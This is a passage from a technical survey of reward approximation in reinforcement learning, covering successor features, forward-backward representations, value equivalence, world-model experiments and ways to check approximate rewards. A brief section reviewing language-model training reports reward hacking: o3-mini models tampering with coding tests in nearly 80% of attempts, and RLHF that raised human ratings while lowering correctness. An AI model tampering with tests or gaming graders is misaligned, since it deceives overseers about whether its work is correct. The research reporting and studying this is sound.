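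The fit with the smallest missed share leads to the worst choice, while a fit that misses more than twice as much leads to the best one. Rebuilding the three rewards from the compressed description and comparing each with the original would reveal the problem at C.

### Successor features

Some methods compress the environment before anyone has specified a reward, so that the agent can plan for many rewards later. With successor features, the agent learns for each policy a function ψ(s, a), the expected discounted sum of the features φ it will encounter after taking action a in state s. If the reward is exactly w · φ, the action's value under that policy is w · ψ, so the agent can reuse ψ for a new reward by changing only the weights w.

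In the two-state example, let one feature count steps spent staying in A, and let the other count the move and every step in B. An agent that always stays has ψ = (100, 0), and one that moves at once has ψ = (0, 100). These two vectors give the correct returns for the true reward, the approximate reward and any other reward that is a weighted sum of the two features.

If the reward isn't an exact weighted sum of the features, the remainder e acts as an ordinary reward error. When e is at most ε for every state and action, ψ is exact, and the agent follows a policy that is optimal for w · φ, the earlier bound limits regret to 2ε/(1 − γ). For the single choice among A, B and C, the largest error is 4.95, so the bound is 9.9.

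The designer usually chooses the features. Touati and Ollivier (2021) point out in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* that this restricts the possible tasks. Sending an agent to an arbitrary goal would require one feature per goal, so infinitely many in a continuous space.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier propose a method that learns the features too. It represents the successor measure with two functions. The forward function F describes where the agent will go from a state and action, and the backward function B describes how the agent can reach them. A short list of numbers, z, identifies each policy. The construction works as follows:

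1. For each z, find F and B such that F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′), multiplied by the data weight ρ(s′, a′), gives the expected discounted visits to (s′, a′) under policy z. B is the same for all policies.
2. Given a reward R, calculate z as the average of R × B over the data.
3. The value of action a under policy z is then F(s, a, z) · z.
4. Define policy z as the one that always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

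Policy z therefore takes the best action according to its own true values, so it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation and is optimal for R. The agent doesn't need to plan again when the reward changes.

In practice, F and B are only approximate. Let ε be the largest average error in F · B over the data, for any starting state and action. Touati and Ollivier prove that regret is then at most

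3ε × max|R|/(1 − γ)

Large errors in places that are rare in the data still count in full in this bound, even though it uses an average. F · B estimates visits divided by the data weight, and taking the average multiplies by that weight again, so ε is the total error in the predicted visits, summed over all destinations. With γ = 0.99, each row of the successor measure contains 100 visits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees a regret of at most 1 only when the total error in those 100 visits is below 1/300, or about one part in 30,000.

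The reward affects the policy only through z, and Touati and Ollivier note that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. For some sets of tasks, a z with very few entries is still enough. In one of their examples, an agent on a ring of positions can go left, go right or stay. If B maps each position to a point on a circle, a z with two entries is enough to send the agent to any goal by the shortest route, however many positions there are.

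The same two numbers can fail completely when there are two goals. For example, a ring might have eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, with a reward of 1 per step at positions 0 and 2. Adding the two points on the circle gives a z that points to position 1. The agent goes there and stays, collecting at most one reward on the way and nothing afterwards. If the rewards are at opposite positions, 0 and 4, the two points cancel and z is zero, the same as if there were no reward.

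Touati and Ollivier observed a milder version of this blurring in a four-room maze where the agent received a reward only at its exact goal. With 25 features, the agent often stopped right next to the goal, and performance dropped. They expect representations with few features to preserve long-range behaviour first, because the strongest patterns in the successor measure tend to vary slowly across the environment.

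In a simulated robot-arm task and a version of the video game Ms. Pacman, the method's success rates rose with the number of features, and its best setting matched methods trained specifically to reach goals. About 100 features were enough for navigation in Ms. Pacman, despite the game's huge number of possible screens. The agent could also avoid forbidden positions and go to the nearer of two goals, although the tests of these tasks were only qualitative.

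Prior knowledge can reduce the number of features. If the reward depends only on part of the state, B needs to describe only that part. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave B the agent's position on the screen instead of the whole image. F still received the whole image, because monsters affect where the agent can go.

### How many features cover every reward

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many features as there are state-action pairs, because the successor measure has full rank and the rank of the product of F and B can't exceed the number of features. In a continuous environment, no finite number of features is enough, so using a larger neural network with a fixed number of features can't make the representation exact.

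They also prove that with fewer features than state-action pairs, the error in the predicted optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards. In that case, some nonzero reward produces z = 0, so the predicted values are all zero. The optimal values aren't all zero, because the inverted Bellman equation would then give a reward of zero. Multiplying the reward by any positive constant still gives z = 0, but it multiplies the optimal values by that constant.

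Part of this result concerns only scale. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal values are at most 1/(1 − γ), and so is the error if z = 0. A large error in the values may also be harmless, since potential shaping can change them greatly without changing the optimal policy.

Even so, an agent that must behave optimally for every possible reward needs almost as many features, at least S(A − 1) for S states with A actions each. Suppose z contains fewer numbers than that. The rewards with z = 0 then form a space of more than S dimensions. Shaping rewards have only S dimensions, one for the potential of each state, so some reward R with z = 0 isn't pure shaping. The agent follows the same policy for R and −R, because z = 0 for both. If that policy were optimal for both, it would have the highest and the lowest possible return under R, so all policies would tie and R would be pure shaping.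 The policy is therefore suboptimal for R or for −R.

With 50 states, z needs at least 50 numbers if there are two actions and at least 450 if there are ten, compared with 500 state-action pairs in the ten-action case. These minimums apply when z must cover every reward function, including arbitrary ones that nobody would want an agent to optimise. In the ring example, where the only tasks are single goals, z needs fewer numbers.

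### Training forward-backward representations

Even with enough features, training may not find the right F and B. F determines the policy whose visits it should predict. Zheng and colleagues show that, because of this circularity, an update doesn't always bring two estimates closer together. The standard proof that repeated updates converge therefore doesn't apply. Whether the method converges in general is an open question.

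The test environment had three states and three actions, so the correct answers could be calculated. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the estimated visit ratios was still about 0.04, and the learned policies differed slightly from the optimal ones. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant also introduced an error of about 0.0001 in the predicted values.

The paper's alternative, one-step FB, removes the circularity by learning the successor measure of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data. For a given reward, the agent takes the action with the highest value under that policy, which amounts to one round of policy improvement. In the three-state environment, all errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps.

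The two error figures aren't directly comparable, because one-step FB has an easier target. It can converge perfectly and still give a suboptimal policy if the task requires several rounds of improvement. Zheng and colleagues therefore also compared the policies on ten sets of simulated control tasks. One-step FB had a higher average score than the original method on eight of them and a slightly lower one on the other two. The largest gain, from 246 to 645, was on a four-legged robot. Five of the eight gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

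These tests compare two training methods with a limited number of features. They show that easier training can matter more than a more ambitious target. However, one-step FB loses the same part of the reward when it averages R × B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this loss may explain its weaker results on some goal-reaching tasks, where the whole reward reduces to a single value of B.

### Value equivalence

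The value equivalence principle, which Grimm and others introduced in 2020, judges a model only by the values it must predict. It begins with a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state. A model is value equivalent if, for each policy and function v, it gives the same result as the true environment for

E[R(s, a) + γv(s′)]

The model's rewards may still be wrong. Suppose γ = 0.9, and an action really gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where v is 10. The result is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. A model with a reward of 0.1 and a next state where v is 11 gives the same result, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10. This model is correct for this v but may be wrong for another function. If the set of functions includes the one that is zero everywhere, only the reward remains in the formula, so the model's reward must be correct on average under every policy in the policy set.

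Adding more functions leaves fewer possible models. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports that the original work proved that only one model remains if any other function can be written as a weighted sum of these functions and there are as many suitably independent policies as actions. With only one model left, the principle no longer simplifies anything.

*VPFlow* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data. It treats two predicted states as equivalent for a goal if they have the same value for that goal, so the model doesn't need to predict every detail of the next state. But states with equal values can need opposite actions, as x and y do.

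Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, extend the principle to models that match the functions only approximately. Let ε be the largest error on any function in the set. Let β be the largest distance from the true values of any policy to the nearest weighted average of the functions. If the set of policies contains every policy, regret is at most

2(ε + 2γβ)/(1 − γ)

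The full theorem also allows some negative weights and predictions over several steps. Matching more functions can lower β, because one of their averages is more likely to be close to any given policy's values. But a small model can't match many functions well, so ε rises. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 8.2 for a model that matches a few functions with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.2, and 9.8 for one that matches many functions with ε = 0.4 and β = 0.05.

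The researchers tested this in Four Rooms, a small grid environment. They limited the rank of each action's transition table to values from 1 to about 100 and trained the models to match between 1 and 19 functions with random values. They measured the true return of each model's optimal policy, averaged over states and ten runs. At the lowest ranks, some models that matched fewer functions more accurately led to better policies than models that matched more functions less accurately.

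The experiment supports the trade-off but doesn't show what the best balance would be in other environments. The functions were random rather than the values of useful policies, and the rank limit applied to the transitions, not the reward. Grimm and colleagues present the returns as a heat map, which shows the pattern but not the exact size of the gain.

### How many dimensions a task needs

*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) studies which information a trained model retains. It defines a task's closure as the smallest set of quantities needed to answer a given set of questions about the future, up to a chosen time. The size of this set can differ from the number of quantities the agent observes. For example, the height of a regular wave is a single number at each moment, but predicting the next height also requires knowing whether the wave is rising or falling.

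In the main experiments, four slowly changing quantities determined part of an image, and a more prominent but irrelevant pattern filled much of the rest. Vakalis trained a world model on these images and tested how well a linear formula could recover the four quantities from the model's internal state. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0 when the formula does no better than guessing the average.

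R² for all four quantities was only 0.10 when the model also had to predict a single value that combined them, compared with 0.77 when it had to predict all four separately. These two setups differed in other ways too, so Vakalis varied only the number of independent targets, from one to four. Each time, the model learned as many quantities as it had targets. Giving a single target more weight in training didn't make the model learn a second quantity.

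A model trained on one reward may therefore keep little beyond the combination that predicts that reward. If the reward is slightly wrong, correcting it could require a quantity the model never learned. The paper doesn't test this directly, because it measures what one can recover from the model rather than the effect of correcting the reward.

The effect disappeared in another environment, where all four quantities were clearly visible in every image and the model learned them just by reconstructing the images. There, a model with a single value target achieved at least 90% of the return of a model with several targets in every paired run. Vakalis limits the claim about the number of targets to linear targets in controlled environments, because a single nonlinear reward that depends on several quantities can force a model to learn more than one of them.

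### When a projection is harmless

In *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, Todorov and Sabatelli (2026) give conditions under which a low-dimensional model loses nothing. They study neural networks in which an encoder turns each state into a long list of features. A fixed projection reduces this list to k numbers, and only these numbers reach the parts of the network that estimate values and choose actions. The projection is orthonormal, meaning it keeps k perpendicular directions without stretching any of them.

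Their theorem assumes that the optimal values are exactly linear in the encoder's original features:

V*(s) = Θφ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of features and Θ is a table of weights with a row for each value the network must predict. If k is at least r, the rank of Θ, the network can still represent the optimal values exactly, because the encoder can adjust its last layer so that the r combinations it needs fall within the directions that the projection keeps. By the same theorem, gradient descent changes the map from features to the k numbers exactly as it would if the network learned that map directly from the same starting point.

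The rank r in this theorem is much smaller than the rank of the successor measure. If the network predicts one value per state, Θ has a single row, so r is at most 1. One number per state is then enough, because the encoder can output the value itself. If the network predicts values for several rewards, r can be as large as the number of rewards. This agrees with Vakalis's finding that more independent targets require more dimensions.

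Todorov and Sabatelli also tested the method on simple control problems, Atari games, simulated robots and ten manipulation tasks. Performance typically matched that of the unrestricted network once k exceeded a small threshold, which depended on the task. In a simulated humanoid task with k = 8, a random projection that wasn't orthonormal made the features grow rapidly and lowered performance, while the network trained reliably with an orthonormal one.

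In both the theorem and the experiments, the encoder can adapt to the task after the designer has fixed the projection. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable encoder exists, not that training will find it. It doesn't cover values that are only approximately linear in the features, or features that are fixed before the reward is known. In the example with A, B and C, an encoder trained on the true rewards might replace the feature values 1, 2 and 5 with 1, 2 and 0. The model would still have only one dimension, but it would represent the reward exactly and the agent would choose B.

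## Experiments on reward error and performance

The bounds in the previous sections limit how much a reward error can reduce performance in the worst case. They don't show whether trained agents with smaller reward errors perform better. Experiments can measure this, but trained models usually have transition errors too, which makes the effect of the reward error hard to isolate.

### Five sizes of one model

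TD-MPC2 is a reinforcement learning method that learns a world model, a reward function and a value function, then searches for the action sequence that scores best in the model. Its developers released versions trained on 80 tasks at once, with between 1 million and 317 million parameters. *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five sizes on cheetah-run, where a simulated animal has to run as fast as possible.

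| Parameters | Return | Reward error | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13.3 | 0.042 | 0.91 |
| 5 million | 26.1 | 0.028 | 0.30 |
| 19 million | 91.5 | 0.053 | 0.28 |
| 48 million | 43.9 | 0.031 | 0.36 |
| 317 million | 0.9 | 0.091 | 2.62 |

The reward errors are all small and have little connection with the returns. The model with the smallest reward error had the third-highest return, and the model with the second-largest error had the highest. The rank correlation between reward error and return is −0.30, where 1 means the two orders are identical and −1 means they are opposite. Without the largest model, the correlation is +0.4, so among the other four, larger reward errors went with slightly higher returns.

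The last column of the table contains a measure that Vakalis calls operator-on-F. It tests how well the model predicts the consequences of five actions in a row:

1. Take a recorded state and the five actions that followed it.
2. Encode the state in the model's internal form and let the model predict five steps ahead, without access to the states in between.
3. Encode the state that the environment actually reached.
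4. Compare the predicted and actual encodings on 18 quantities, which are the model's reward, its value, and the 16 directions in which the encodings vary most.
5. Divide each difference by the standard deviation of that quantity, then take the root mean square over all quantities and starting points.

A model that always predicted the average would have a rollout error of 1. The best model has an error of 0.28, but the largest model has an error of 2.62, much worse than always predicting the average. Models with larger rollout errors tended to have lower returns (rank correlation −0.90).

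The largest model's collapse may therefore come from its transitions, which can mislead a planner even when the reward function is perfect. The rollout measure can also miss reward errors because it applies the same learned reward function to the predicted and actual states, so an error that is equal in both cancels out.

Even if return were unrelated to the errors, a rank correlation of at least 0.90 in either direction would occur 8% of the time with only five models, and one of at least 0.30 would occur 68% of the time. The observed correlation of −0.90 stays at −0.80 or stronger when any single model is left out. Vakalis also gives a 95% interval from −0.90 to −0.70, but it comes from resampling the starting points, so it doesn't reflect the uncertainty from having only five models, all trained by the same recipe.

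All five performed poorly. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, a 2026 paper on faster planning, TD-MPC2 averages 887 on the same task, almost ten times the best return in the sweep. The largest model did well on two other tasks from the same collection, returning about 800 to 930 with low rollout errors. Across several tasks and sizes, Vakalis found a weaker partial correlation of −0.49 between rollout error and return.

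Much of the difference between the correlations of −0.30 and −0.90 comes from how the errors are scaled. A reward error of 0.09 matters little if rewards range widely between 0 and 1, but a lot if nearly all are below 0.1. When Vakalis divided the reward error by the spread of the rewards, as the rollout measure does, the scaled error's correlation with return was also −0.90.

Even without this scaling, the largest model had the largest reward error of the five. A follow-up paper, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), describes this model's reward fit as near the best, which contradicts the original table. The model with the largest reward error was the one that failed, but an error of 0.091 doesn't seem high enough to predict total failure.

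A low rollout error does not guarantee good decisions. Vakalis also tested three copies of LeWorldModel, a world model that learns from video without rewards. On cheetah-run, their rollout error was 0.38, compared with 0.84 for a TD-MPC2 model trained on that task alone, measured on observations that both kinds of model share. In the follow-up, Vakalis varied the actions and tested how well the copies predicted the resulting change in running speed five steps later. All three did worse than a prediction that the actions make no difference.

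A planner relies on these differences because it chooses actions by comparing their predicted results. However, five copies of another model, PreJEPA, didn't fail this badly, and the test didn't measure return. Smolyanskiy (2026) reports a related problem in the game LunarLander, where prediction errors kept falling long after the agent's performance had collapsed.

### Eleven models with one planner

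*ε-WM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model that adapts when a robot's dynamics suddenly change. The researchers compared it with ten others on a simulated running robot with one failed leg joint. The failure moved to a different joint twice in each 240-step run, and the models received no information about which joint had failed.

All eleven models used the same planner. At every step it generated 500 action sequences, each 30 steps long, kept the 50 with the highest predicted reward, and generated new sequences close to those. After five rounds, the robot carried out the first action of the resulting plan. The results cover 48 test episodes and five separately trained copies of each model.

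More accurate models tended to yield higher returns, with a rank correlation of 0.75. A correlation this strong would occur about 1% of the time if accuracy and return were unrelated. It falls to about 0.66 without ε-WM, which had the smallest error and the highest return.

The errors in this comparison are in the predicted states. The planner used the task's own formula to calculate the reward from the predicted speed and the chosen actions, so the reward function was correct. The comparison therefore shows how transition errors affect return, but it doesn't test a learned reward.

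Individual models could depart a long way from the trend. These five illustrate it:

| Model | Error in predicted states | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ε-WM | 0.124 | 93.1 |
| ReBAL | 0.166 | 71.2 |
| MOLe | 0.204 | 79.3 |
| MTS3 | 0.208 | −11.9 |
| GPMM | 0.395 | −8.7 |

MOLe and MTS3 had almost the same error, but MOLe had the second-highest return of the eleven methods and MTS3 had the lowest. At the fortieth predicted step, MTS3 had the third-smallest error.

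One possible reason is that the errors are averages over action sequences fixed in advance, while the planner searches 2,500 sequences at every step for the highest predicted reward. A model with a small average error can still overestimate the reward of some sequences, and the search favors those sequences. The order of the returns is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference from ε-WM includes zero for six of the ten other models.

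Both experiments suggest that models that predict future states better tend to perform better. Among the eleven models, state error predicted return fairly well. In the TD-MPC2 sweep, reward error hardly predicted return, but rollout error, which is closer to the error that Zhang and colleagues measured, predicted it well. The two correlations have opposite signs only because one uses error and the other uses accuracy.

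Vakalis points out that the reward errors differ by only a factor of about three, which makes the models hard to tell apart. This can't fully explain the weak result for reward error, since the state errors of the eleven models vary about as much. Scaling probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues measured each part of the state relative to its normal spread, and when Vakalis did the same, the sweep's reward error predicted return equally well.

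The sweep varied the size of one kind of model, while the comparison varied the kind of model and kept the size at about 0.7 million parameters. Neither experiment held the transitions fixed and changed only the reward, as a test of reward error alone would require.

### Predicting the reward directly

Transitions matter less when the agent makes a single choice and can predict the reward of each option directly. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) study this case for AI agents that develop machine learning programs. The agent writes many candidate programs, runs them to measure their scores, and builds on the best. A run can take hours, so predicting which program will score higher saves time.

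An agent can use a world model to predict how each run will go and then judge the result. Lee and colleagues instead propose a world reward model that predicts which program is better without describing the runs.

They prove a regret bound for each approach when scores lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a run has H stages, the world model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each stage, and the score it assigns to a final result is wrong by at most ε. The regret is then at most

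2(min{1, Hδ} + ε)

If a direct predictor of the expected score is wrong by at most e, its regret is at most 2e. With 10 stages, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.01, the regret bound for the world model is 0.42, compared with 0.10 for a direct predictor with e = 0.05. As with the action gap, neither predictor causes any loss if the best candidate leads the next by more than twice the error in the predicted scores.

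The bounds favor direct prediction only when e is smaller than Hδ + ε. A direct predictor trained on too few runs could easily have a larger error. Lee and colleagues also prove that no prediction from the task and the code alone can beat the best possible decision from the same information. This limit applies to both approaches, so it doesn't show which one a model of limited size will learn better.

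Their example of a world model that always leads to the wrong choice depends on such a limit. Each of two programs produces a reward of 0 or 1, followed by ten irrelevant results that are also 0 or 1. For each program, the model must use a single number as the probability of a 1 in all eleven places.

| Program | True chance of reward | Chance of a 1 in each irrelevant place | Model's single number |
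|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The number that best fits all the results is their average, which for the first program is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16. The model therefore always picks the second program and has a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If it fitted only the reward, it would assign the programs 0.8 and 0.3 and always choose correctly. With these probabilities, a single irrelevant result is enough to reverse the choice.

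The model's predicted rewards are wrong by 0.64 and 0.55, so this isn't a case of a small reward error with a large effect. But averaged over all eleven places, its probabilities are wrong by only about 0.1, so a test of overall prediction quality would greatly understate the reward error. A second adjustable number for each program would solve the problem.

Lee and colleagues trained a model called ForeCritic on 5,000 pairs of programs with known scores. On 12,438 other pairs from 26 tasks, it identified the better program 79.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% before this training. Many of the test programs had also appeared in training, as part of other pairs. On the 501 pairs where both programs were new, it was right 71.5% of the time. The training data covered all 26 tasks, so these results don't measure performance on new tasks.

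In an earlier study, two large general-purpose language models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, were right on 61.5% and 58.8% of the pairs in the full collection. Unlike ForeCritic, these models weren't trained on the outcomes of such runs, so the comparison doesn't show whether direct prediction beats a world model trained on the same data.

Lee and colleagues then tested ForeCritic in the agents AIDE, ML-Master and ForeAgent. They also tested Jev, a fast general-purpose decision model, which was right on only 56.0% of the pairs.

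| Agent | Mean score, original method | Mean score, Jev | Mean score, ForeCritic | Mean time, original method | Mean time, ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 3,164 s | 725 s |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 3,711 s | 497 s |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 4,111 s | 884 s |

In all three agents, the more accurate predictor led to a higher mean score. Of the experiments considered so far, this one most directly links the accuracy of reward predictions to performance. But each mean covers only ten tasks, with one run per task, and Lee and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive. The scores are also hard to average, because their scales differ and a lower number is better on three of the tasks, so the time savings are easier to interpret.

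Picking the likely winner more accurately doesn't always increase reward. Suppose one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with a probability of 51% and 0 otherwise. The second program wins more often, but its average score is 0.31. A model that perfectly predicts the more likely winner would choose the second program and score 0.29 less on average than if it chose the first. ForeCritic's training rewards picking the winner, so its accuracy measures a form of disagreement rather than regret.

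Lee and colleagues also calculate how much accuracy is worth when an agent chooses among many candidates. They assume that true and predicted scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ. The candidate with the highest prediction then beats the average candidate by

ρ × σ × e_K

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and e_K is the average maximum of K standard normal numbers. A pairwise accuracy of 79.4% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.80, and 61.5% to about 0.35. The less accurate predictor would need 907 candidates to match what the more accurate one achieves with 8.

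Under these assumptions, considering more candidates always helps a predictor with any accuracy above chance. It may not help when a few candidates have badly inflated scores, as in the earlier example with 1,000 outcomes.

### Reward changes in language models

Xu trained two versions of a language model with 72 billion parameters that also accepts images. Three reward models scored each version's answers, one for safety, one for human values and one for general requests. For the second version, Xu slightly modified the safety reward model but kept the other two reward models, the training data and the proportions of each kind of data the same.

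The two trained versions performed quite differently on a range of safety and human-values tests unlike the training data, so changing one of three reward models was enough to alter behaviour broadly. A third version, which differed from the first by a minor step in data selection, also performed significantly differently.

This comparison matches the theorems more closely than the TD-MPC2 sweep does, because the reward changed while the data stayed the same. But the theorems depend on the largest change in reward, and a slightly modified reward model can still score some answers very differently. The third version also suggests that the results are sensitive to training details in general. Comparing several runs with each reward model would help separate the effect of the reward from random variation.

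Xu also discusses 2025 experiments in which Liang and others trained a model on a mixture of datasets with different rewards. They changed the proportions of the datasets or left one out. Removing ScienceQA, a dataset of science questions, caused large changes across several tests, and the effects of different datasets were not additive.

In Xu's framework, the data mixture affects how the model combines its rewards into one effective reward. Xu calls these results only suggestive, because it is unclear how much removing a dataset changes the effective reward. Removing a dataset also removes practice on its questions, which could lower performance even if the reward for every answer stayed the same.

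Other experiments that Xu reviews involve rewards with an important omission:

- OpenAI's o3-mini models learned to tamper with the tests in coding tasks when the reward depended only on passing them. Attempts to cheat reached nearly 80%. With a grader that penalised tampering, the models learned not to cheat.
- Training the language model Qwen2.5-7B for correct reasoning raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 13.6% to 28.4%. The share of answers that met all of the user's other instructions fell from 16.0% to 10.5%.
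- After training on human feedback, a model's answers gained 9.4 points in human evaluations but lost 1.8 points in actual correctness.

In these cases, better performance under the approximate reward came with worse performance on something the reward left out or measured badly. But these reward errors aren't small in the sense of the regret bound. For example, a program that passes only because of tampering receives full reward when it should receive none.

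A smaller addition can also change behaviour usefully. Aggarwal and Welleck, whose 2025 work Xu reviews, trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.0003 for each token above or below a requested length. The model learned to follow the length requests and still reasoned well. This fits Xu's account of a small extra reward that decides between equally correct answers. However, missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.3, so the penalty isn't always small compared with the reward for correctness.

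### Telling a jump from a steep change

Xu's experiments show strong sensitivity in trained models, but they don't establish a discontinuity. At a discontinuity, behaviour changes by at least a fixed amount no matter how small the reward change. A single comparison between two reward models can't distinguish such a jump from a steep but continuous change, so testing for one requires a series of ever smaller reward changes.

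Limited training can also make the trained policy change gradually where the optimal policy jumps. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, and the first action's reward is 0.01 higher. The agent has one adjustable number for each action and picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its number. Both probabilities start at 0.5, and training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

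| Training steps (step size 0.1) | Probability of first action, first is better by 0.01 | Probability of first action, second is better by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Exact optimum | 1 | 0 |

After any fixed number of training steps, the probability changes continuously as the difference in reward passes through zero. More training makes the change steeper, but only the exact optimum changes discontinuously.

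Two training runs may also end with very different policies for reasons unrelated to a tie in the reward. If an agent tries one strategy early and succeeds, it may practise that strategy more and never learn a better one. A small change in the reward or the data can affect which strategy it tries first, even when the optimal policy stays the same.

A large change in a trained model's behaviour is therefore not direct evidence that the optimal policy jumped, and a small change doesn't rule out a jump. If Xu's two versions had behaved identically, the modified reward might have been too close to the original to overcome the action gaps, or training might have stopped before the difference became visible. The theorems hold whatever the experiments show, because they describe exact optima, which training rarely reaches. Experiments can measure how sensitive a particular training method is to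 changes in the reward, and how much true return the agent loses because of them.

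## Ways to check an approximate reward

A designer who compresses a known reward function still has the original, so they can measure what the compression lost before an agent acts on the result. A reward learned from people is harder to check because there is usually only a sample of true rewards to compare it with.

### The reconstruction test

One direct check is to rebuild the original reward from the model's compressed description:

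1. Encode the reward in the model's terms. In a reduced-rank model, this means finding the weights on the features. In a model with merged states, it means finding one number for each block and action.
2. Decode it onto the original states. Multiply each state's features by the weights, or give every state in a block the block's number.
3. Subtract the original reward from the decoded reward for each state and action.
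4. Find the policy that is optimal for the decoded reward.
5. Summarise the size of the differences in three ways: as an average weighted by the data, as a maximum over all states and actions, and as an average over the new policy's visits.

If a block gives equal weight to two states with rewards of 1.00 and 0.988, encoding averages them to 0.994 and decoding assigns that value to both. The decoded rewards differ from the originals by −0.006 and +0.006, respectively.

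"Reconstruction test" is a descriptive name, not an established one, but parts of the procedure exist under other names. The data-weighted average is close to the residual that statisticians examine after a least-squares fit. Before testing a world model's predictions, Vakalis uses a "capture" check, which requires a linear formula to recover a task variable, such as running speed, from the model's internal state on test cases not used to fit the formula. This checks one variable, not a whole reward function. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* also works backwards from a compressed description, but it rebuilds the transitions from action values and takes the rewards as known.

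The three summaries can disagree completely. In the earlier example with options A, B and C and a single feature, they come from these numbers:

| Option | Original reward | Decoded reward | Difference | Share of data | Share of new policy's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 49.95% | 0% |
| B | 2 | 1.98 | −0.02 | 49.95% | 0% |
| C | 0 | 4.95 | +4.95 | 0.1% | 100% |

The average absolute difference between the approximate and true rewards, weighted by the data, is 0.02, and the fit misses only 1% of the sum of squared rewards. A designer who accepted anything below 5% would accept this model. The largest difference is 4.95, at option C. The agent chooses C, so the average difference over the new policy's visits is also 4.95.

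The largest difference is easy to find among three options, but with millions of states a designer can only check a sample, and the largest difference in the sample may be far below the true maximum. If C makes up 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 choices has a 37% chance of missing it, while following the new policy finds it at once.

### Why one test is not enough

The third summary depends on the policy, so it goes out of date whenever the agent optimises again. Suppose there is a fourth option, D, with a true reward of 0 and a decoded reward of 3. In the first test, the agent chooses C, where the true and decoded rewards differ by 4.95. If the designer corrects only C, the agent chooses D next, where the difference is 3. The agent chooses B only after the designer corrects D as well.

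Correcting the reward in one state can also increase errors in others, because states share features. In the two-feature version of the example, giving C a third of the data instead of 0.1% cuts the error at C from 3.03 to 0.02, but raises the error at A from 0.09 to 0.23 and at B from 0.06 to 0.15. These larger errors don't change the optimal policy in the example, but they might in a model with more options, if one of them were nearly as good as B.

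*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in a maze where an agent has to get round a wall. Two versions of a method that learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations produced policies with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. When new policies were trained from scratch on the two final learned rewards, the returns fell to −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards were reasonable along the original policies' paths but not along the new policies' paths.

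Even repeated tests of the new policy can miss reward errors in the options it rejects. The regret bound based on average errors has one term for the new policy's path and one for the best policy's path, and these tests measure only the first. If the model scored option A correctly at 1 but option B at 0.5 instead of 2, an agent choosing between them would take A and find no error. It would lose 1 at every choice, and repeating the test would not reveal the loss. Testing some of the rejected options reduces this risk.

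### Exact rewards with bad policies, and the reverse

Reconstructing the reward perfectly doesn't guarantee a good policy. States x and y need opposite actions, but the first step from either state gives no reward whatever the agent does. Merging them therefore changes no reward, and all three summaries are zero. The merged model still loses 4.41 on average because x and y have different transitions, which the test doesn't check.

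If the transitions are correct, a maximum difference of ε between the approximate and true rewards limits regret to at most 2ε/(1 − γ), but it doesn't guarantee the same optimal policy. The two-state example passes any test that accepts errors below 1%, yet its optimal policy reverses.

An inaccurate reconstruction of the reward can also produce a good policy. If the model scored C at −5 instead of 0, the maximum difference would be 5, slightly more than before, but the agent would correctly choose B. Potential shaping is a more extreme case, since it changed a reward in the two-state example by 49.5 without changing the optimal policy.

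A failed reconstruction shows where the reward is wrong. Whether the error matters depends on the decision.

### Testing the decision

The simplest test compares the action gap in each state with the error margin 2ε/(1 − γ). The designer usually doesn't know the gaps under the true reward, but can use the gaps under the approximate reward instead, because the argument still holds when the two rewards are swapped. If the approximate gap exceeds the margin in every state, the policy that is optimal for the approximate reward is also optimal for the true one.

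In the two-state example, the approximate reward gives a gap of 0.2. A possible error of 0.006 gives a margin of 1.2. The gap is smaller than the margin, so the test fails, which correctly indicates that staying might be better.

This margin can be a hundred times too cautious, as in the earlier problem with one state and rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. A sharper test compares where the two actions lead. Let d be the discounted visits of an agent that starts in state s and follows the planned policy. Let d′ be the visits if it takes another action once and then follows the policy. No reward error of up to ε can reverse the two if

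predicted lead > ε × Σ|d − d′|

The sum runs over all states and actions. Visits that both plans share cancel, and the worst case at each remaining visit is an error of ε in the harmful direction. A policy is optimal exactly when taking a different action once, then returning to the policy, never improves the result, so it is enough to make one comparison for each state and alternative action.

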